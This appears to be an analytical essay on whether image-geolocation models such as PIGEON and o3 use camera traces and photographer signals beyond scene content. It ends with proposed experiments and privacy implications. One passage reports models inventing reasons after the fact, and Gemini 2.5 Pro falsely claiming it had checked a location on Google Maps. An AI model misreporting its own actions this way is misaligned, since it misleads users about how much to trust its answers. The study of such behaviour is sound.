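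Haas and colleagues anticipated one shortcut and put the month in the captions so that the network would not simply associate snow with polar latitudes. None of the caption components they list describes the camera. Such captions can't prevent a shortcut by themselves, because they train the encoder to represent the month, and the linear layer can still use it. According to the supplement to *PIGEON*, the system identified a picture's month correctly 45% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Every picture of Kyrgyzstan dates from October to December, so the month is itself a coverage clue.

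Another PIGEON experiment suggests that scene content matters a great deal. When a simpler version of the model was given one picture instead of four, its country accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.7%. The same camera took all four pictures, so the other three add a lot of scenery but little evidence about the camera generation. However, the extra views may also show the front or back of the car, and averaging four embeddings could make a faint trace easier to detect.

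The supplement also contains heat maps for two pictures, one from Canada and one from New Zealand. Haas and colleagues write that the model attends to vegetation, road markings, utility posts and signs, clues that professional players also value. They conclude that this makes the system's strong performance explainable, but two pictures are too few to support that conclusion. The maps show how parts of each picture relate to its correct caption, such as "This photo is located in Canada", which differs somewhat from the decision the linear layer makes when it chooses a cell.

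PIGEON was most uncertain about tunnels, water, forests, dark places, indoor scenes and football stadiums. Its high uncertainty in empty tunnels suggests that the camera alone isn't enough to identify a location. But the researchers measured uncertainty over all 2,203 cells, so it could be high even when the camera revealed the country. Google may also have used different equipment indoors and on water, which would remove the usual camera cues.

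### What transfer to Street View can show

Haas and colleagues trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on about 4.2 million Flickr photographs and 341,000 pictures of landmarks from Wikipedia. They used no Street View pictures. They then tested it on GWS15k, a collection that consists entirely of Street View, against the published results of the previous best system, GeoDecoder:

| Result on GWS15k | GeoDecoder | PIGEOTTO |
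|---|---|---|
| Median error | About 2,500 km | 415 km |
| Within 25 km | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| Within 750 km | 26.9% | 65.7% |

The two systems probably weren't tested on exactly the same pictures, because GWS15k was not public and Haas and colleagues had to rebuild it using its published method. But the difference in the systems' errors is too large for this to explain much of it. PIGEOTTO's additional training on landmark pictures also explains little of the difference. When the researchers trained PIGEOTTO on the Flickr photographs alone, as GeoDecoder's developers had done, its median error rose only to 441 km.

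PIGEOTTO could not have learned from these training photographs that a roof rack suggests Kyrgyzstan. Any links it had learned between phones and countries would not have helped much, because Google's cameras took all the test pictures. Most of its success must therefore come from scene content. A small part may come from Street View cues such as the roof rack, because OpenAI trained the underlying encoder on 400 million captioned web images, which may have included Street View screenshots.

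This is good evidence that a network can locate Street View pictures without training on images from Google's cameras. PIGEON did train on such images, however, and may still use traces of those cameras. The fivefold reduction in error doesn't measure how much PIGEOTTO depends on camera traces, because GeoDecoder also trained on Flickr and both systems faced the same change of camera. The error may have fallen because PIGEOTTO learned more about scenery, even if it also learned to associate certain phones with certain countries.

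The one-picture version of PIGEON placed 82.8% of its Street View test pictures within 750 km, about 17 percentage points more than PIGEOTTO did on GWS15k. Knowledge of Google's cameras could account for some of that gap, but PIGEON was also trained on far more pictures of ordinary roads, and the two tests cover different places. A breakdown by country would be more informative. If PIGEON uses camera cues, its advantage should be greatest where the equipment is most distinctive, as in India or Kenya.

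In two of the tests on Flickr pictures, where traces of the phone or photographer could help, PIGEOTTO placed 62.2% and 63.2% of the pictures within 750 km of their true locations. These scores don't show how much those traces helped, partly because many test pictures were taken near training pictures. In the four older benchmarks, 58% to 77% of the pictures were taken within 100 metres of a training picture, compared with 8% in GWS15k.

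The supplement to *PIGEON* includes a picture of a person drinking from a red cup, which PIGEOTTO placed within 13 km of the right position. Something about the photographer or the camera could have helped, but so could the cup, the person's clothes or luck. In the same set of examples, PIGEOTTO failed on pictures of a water bottle and of a buoy in the sea.

### What heat maps can miss

In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested heat maps more thoroughly. They trained a ResNet50 to tell France, India and Japan apart, using 100,000 street-level pictures from OpenStreetView-5M. The model classified 87.4% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

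For 600 other pictures, the researchers made heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the network's answer. They used a segmentation program to outline objects in those regions and drew a box around each. The boxed objects included vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings. In a deletion test, the researchers covered the boxes and measured how far accuracy fell. In an insertion test, they covered everything else and measured how much accuracy remained. For comparison, they repeated both tests with random boxes of similar size.

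The boxes from the heat maps mattered more than random ones in both tests, whichever heat-map method the researchers used, so some parts of a picture are much more useful to the network than others. But a box around a wall also contains the camera's colours and texture, so the insertion test doesn't isolate the wall. Volunteers took these pictures with their own equipment, and the paper describes no rule to prevent one contributor's pictures from appearing in both the training and test sets. With only three countries, a few prolific contributors could provide a useful clue to the country.

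Heat maps have a more basic weakness, which is that they can understate a trace that covers the whole picture. A ResNet50 reduces a picture of the size used here to a grid of 7 × 7 cells before classifying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a road sign in one cell adds 1.00 to the score for Japan, and that the camera's colour rendering adds 0.05 in every cell. The colour rendering adds 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 in total, more than twice as much as the sign. But on the heat map, the sign's cell has a value of 1.05 and every other cell has 0.05, so the sign appears to be the main evidence.

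The deletion test would match the map, since covering the sign's cell would remove 1.05 points and covering another cell would remove only 0.05. Yet the sign's cell alone would score 1.05, while the other cells together would score 2.40. Real networks don't combine evidence this simply, but the example shows how a method can correctly identify the most important object and still miss the most important cue. To detect a trace like this, researchers have to change it everywhere in the image at once.

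### False metadata and unchanged pixels

Chatbots can explain their guesses in words, and some can also read a file's metadata. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, tested both abilities in o3. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that the model narrowly beat Patterson over five rounds. It made the better guess in only two rounds, but those guesses were close enough to win on points. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson as saying that o3 got all five countries right.

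As described earlier, o3 also rejected the false GPS position that Patterson planted in a picture of the Andes. It suggested the file might be a re-encoded Street View frame. The test is good evidence that o3 neither needed correct GPS data nor automatically accepted false data.

However, Patterson's test does not show whether the model uses camera traces, because Patterson changed only the text fields. Any traces from the original camera still pointed to the true country, as did the mountains and plants, so the model would have given the same answer with or without using those traces. A test of the traces would keep the Andean scene but change the image's resolution and colours to match those of another camera, such as the cheaper one that Google uses in India.

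Other studies of chatbots have the same limitation. Forging EXIF data did not change GPT-4o's behaviour in *GEO-Detective* (2025), which tested ways of protecting pictures from geolocation. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) describes removing all EXIF fields from Street View pictures before showing them to models. That stops a model from reading the camera's name, but the pictures still reflect any differences between Google's cameras.

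### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

Finding out which cues a chatbot uses would be much easier if its explanations were reliable. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations with those of three GeoGuessr experts, including the 2025 world champion. The experts wrote 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes. They cited infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. A separate category, "meta information", covers the Street View car, camera quality and where Google has taken pictures.

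A language model judged how closely each step of one explanation matched another explanation. It did this in both directions, and the researchers combined the results into an F-measure from 0 to 100. Some of the results were:

| Who or what gave the explanation | Country correct | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0–97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
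| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 22.4 |
| Language model told the location but shown no picture | – | 18.1 |

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures don't describe the newest systems. The comparison between the two columns matters more here. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country far more often than GPT-4.1, but its reasons agreed slightly less with the experts'. Qwen3-VL-8B was right almost two-thirds of the time, although its explanations scored only a little higher than ones written without seeing the picture.

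Low agreement with the experts doesn't prove that a model gave the wrong reasons. Even the experts agreed with each other only moderately, because a scene can contain several good clues and nobody listed them all. Talreja and colleagues found clearer problems when they read the models' explanations, which often stated the location first and then justified it, sometimes with objects that weren't in the picture. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named Ukraine but claimed to have confirmed the exact spot on Google Maps, which it couldn't open.

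A chatbot could therefore infer a country from the camera's colours but give a bollard as its reason. It could also mention the camera because players' guides do, even if the camera didn't affect its guess. A stated reason is only a hypothesis about what the model used. Researchers can test it by removing the bollard or changing the colours, then asking again to see whether the guess changes.

Written reasoning may not be necessary for a good guess. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten claims that GPT-4o became more accurate at GeoGuessr when a team told it not to write out its reasoning, though this is only an informal report.

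Talreja and colleagues also noticed that models tended to miss small details, such as distant snow poles and the stripes at the end of a bridge. They suggest that shrinking the picture may remove these details before the model can use them. Models would then have to rely more on large features, including hills, vegetation and any camera trace that affects the whole frame.

### Did o3 guess from the photographer?

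The model o3 may have used clues about the photographer when it correctly guessed that a photograph of a home-made flag among rocks was taken near Gorak Shep in Nepal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader suggests that o3 reasoned about what sort of person would plant such a flag and where they would go. The blog's author doubts this because the model's reasoning referred to the trail through Gorak Shep to Everest Base Camp, not to the base camp itself.

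He then tried pictures of other mountains. The model recognised Mount Fuji, but it placed a close-up from Mount Olympus in the American Midwest, and even with the full photograph, Olympus was only its third guess. Another reader had tested ten photographs and concluded that o3 did best at tourist sites. Both explanations of the Nepal guess concern where people in general take pictures, which the model could use as prior odds without recognising anything about this photographer.

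Astral Codex Ten had also mirrored every picture to make it harder to match with Street View. Mirroring helps with that, but it leaves colour rendering unchanged and only moves the darkening in one corner to the opposite one.

### How to test the camera and the photographer directly

No published experiment appears to have changed the camera traces in a photograph while keeping the scene the same, and measured whether a model's predicted country changed. Together, the pairs of photographs in PairCams, the shampoo-bottle experiment and the three-step test used for hospitals provide all the methods needed for such an experiment.

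Suppose researchers choose six countries and six phone models. Volunteers in each country photograph every scene with all six phones from the same position, and also photograph a blank wall. Each phone model then accounts for one-sixth of every country's pictures, so across the whole collection it provides no evidence of the country.

The researchers build two training sets of equal size from these pictures. One keeps the phones balanced, while in the other, 60% of each country's pictures come from a phone assigned to that country and 8% from each of the other five. Recognising a phone in the second set would favour its assigned country over any other by a factor of 7.5, close to the factor of 6.8 by which an iPhone favours the United States over India. The researchers train the same network on each set and test both versions on balanced pictures of new scenes by new photographers.

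If guesses change with the phone only in the network trained on photos that link phones to places, that link caused the effect. If the balanced network's guesses also change with the phone, the effect there probably came from an encoder trained on other data.

The test needs many scenes because the effect may be small. Suppose changing the phone moves the guess to the new phone's assigned country in 5% of scenes, moves it away from that country in 2%, and leaves it unchanged in the rest. With 100 scenes, that would be five changes in the expected direction and two in the other. If the phone had no effect, at least five of the seven changes would still go in the expected direction about 23% of the time. With 1,000 scenes, the counts would be 50 and 20, and the probability of a split at least that uneven in the expected direction would fall to well below one in a thousand.

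Testing a finished system, such as a chatbot, is harder because nobody knows which phones it may associate with which countries. Researchers can still check whether its guesses differ more between two phones than between repeated shots from the same phone. They need the repeated shots because a chatbot may answer differently each time. The volunteers should never have posted photographs online.

The next step is to edit the traces by giving one phone's picture another phone's colours, corner darkening and compression. An equally strong edit that resembles none of the phones would show whether the model was reacting to one phone's look or just to an unusual picture. The researchers could then cover most of the scene, as in the probing experiments, or use the blank walls.

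To test whether a model uses photographer signals, researchers could have two volunteers photograph the same streets with the same phones. The training set would include other pictures by the first volunteer but none by the second. If the model located the first volunteer's new pictures more accurately, its knowledge of the streets couldn't explain the difference. The researchers would need many pairs of volunteers and should repeat the test with the roles reversed, because one volunteer may take more informative pictures.

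| Outcome | What it would mean | Consequence for someone who deletes metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses change with the phone in ordinary scenes | The system uses camera traces | The picture still contains a clue from the camera |
| Guesses change only when the scene is hidden or blank | The system uses traces when it has little else | Close-ups and plain backgrounds may be less private than they seem |
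| Guesses don't change, although a probe can identify the phone | The trace is present but has no detectable effect | The scene is the main remaining risk |
| The network places familiar photographers' pictures better | The system uses photographer signals | Other pictures posted with a location may reduce privacy |
| Guesses are right with the scene hidden and phones balanced | Some evidence from the scene remains, perhaps the daylight | Hiding objects may not be enough |

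A negative result would apply only to the phones and systems tested. For example, photos from six popular phones might look too similar to affect a system's guess, while the unusual colours of an old camera's photos could still affect it.

### What deleting metadata leaves behind

Deleting EXIF fields is still worth doing because it removes any GPS position and the camera's name. But a model that can recognise the scene can find the location without those fields, as o3 did with screenshots. If the direct test found that systems also use camera traces, a screenshot would protect people less than they expect.

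The extra risk from a common phone would usually be small, because the same brands are popular in many countries. The risk could be greater for someone with an unusual camera, or for someone who posts many pictures with their location and then posts another anonymously. Changing phones would not remove a photographer's distinctive way of framing or editing.

Current privacy tools concentrate on the scene. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to rank visible clues, such as signs, buildings and road markings, and propose small edits to the most revealing ones. A different paper, also titled *GeoCloak* (2026), describes another tool of the same name that looks for landmarks, text, cultural clues and spatial patterns. Small edits can remove a shop sign, but they would leave a camera trace in the rest of the picture unless the editing software also redrew or recompressed that area.

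Shrinking a picture, recompressing it and altering its colours might weaken those traces. In the training experiments, blur, colour changes and greyscale reduced networks' sensitivity to the camera without eliminating it, but those experiments changed how the networks learned. The direct test could also measure whether similar edits to a single photograph would protect it from an existing geolocation system.
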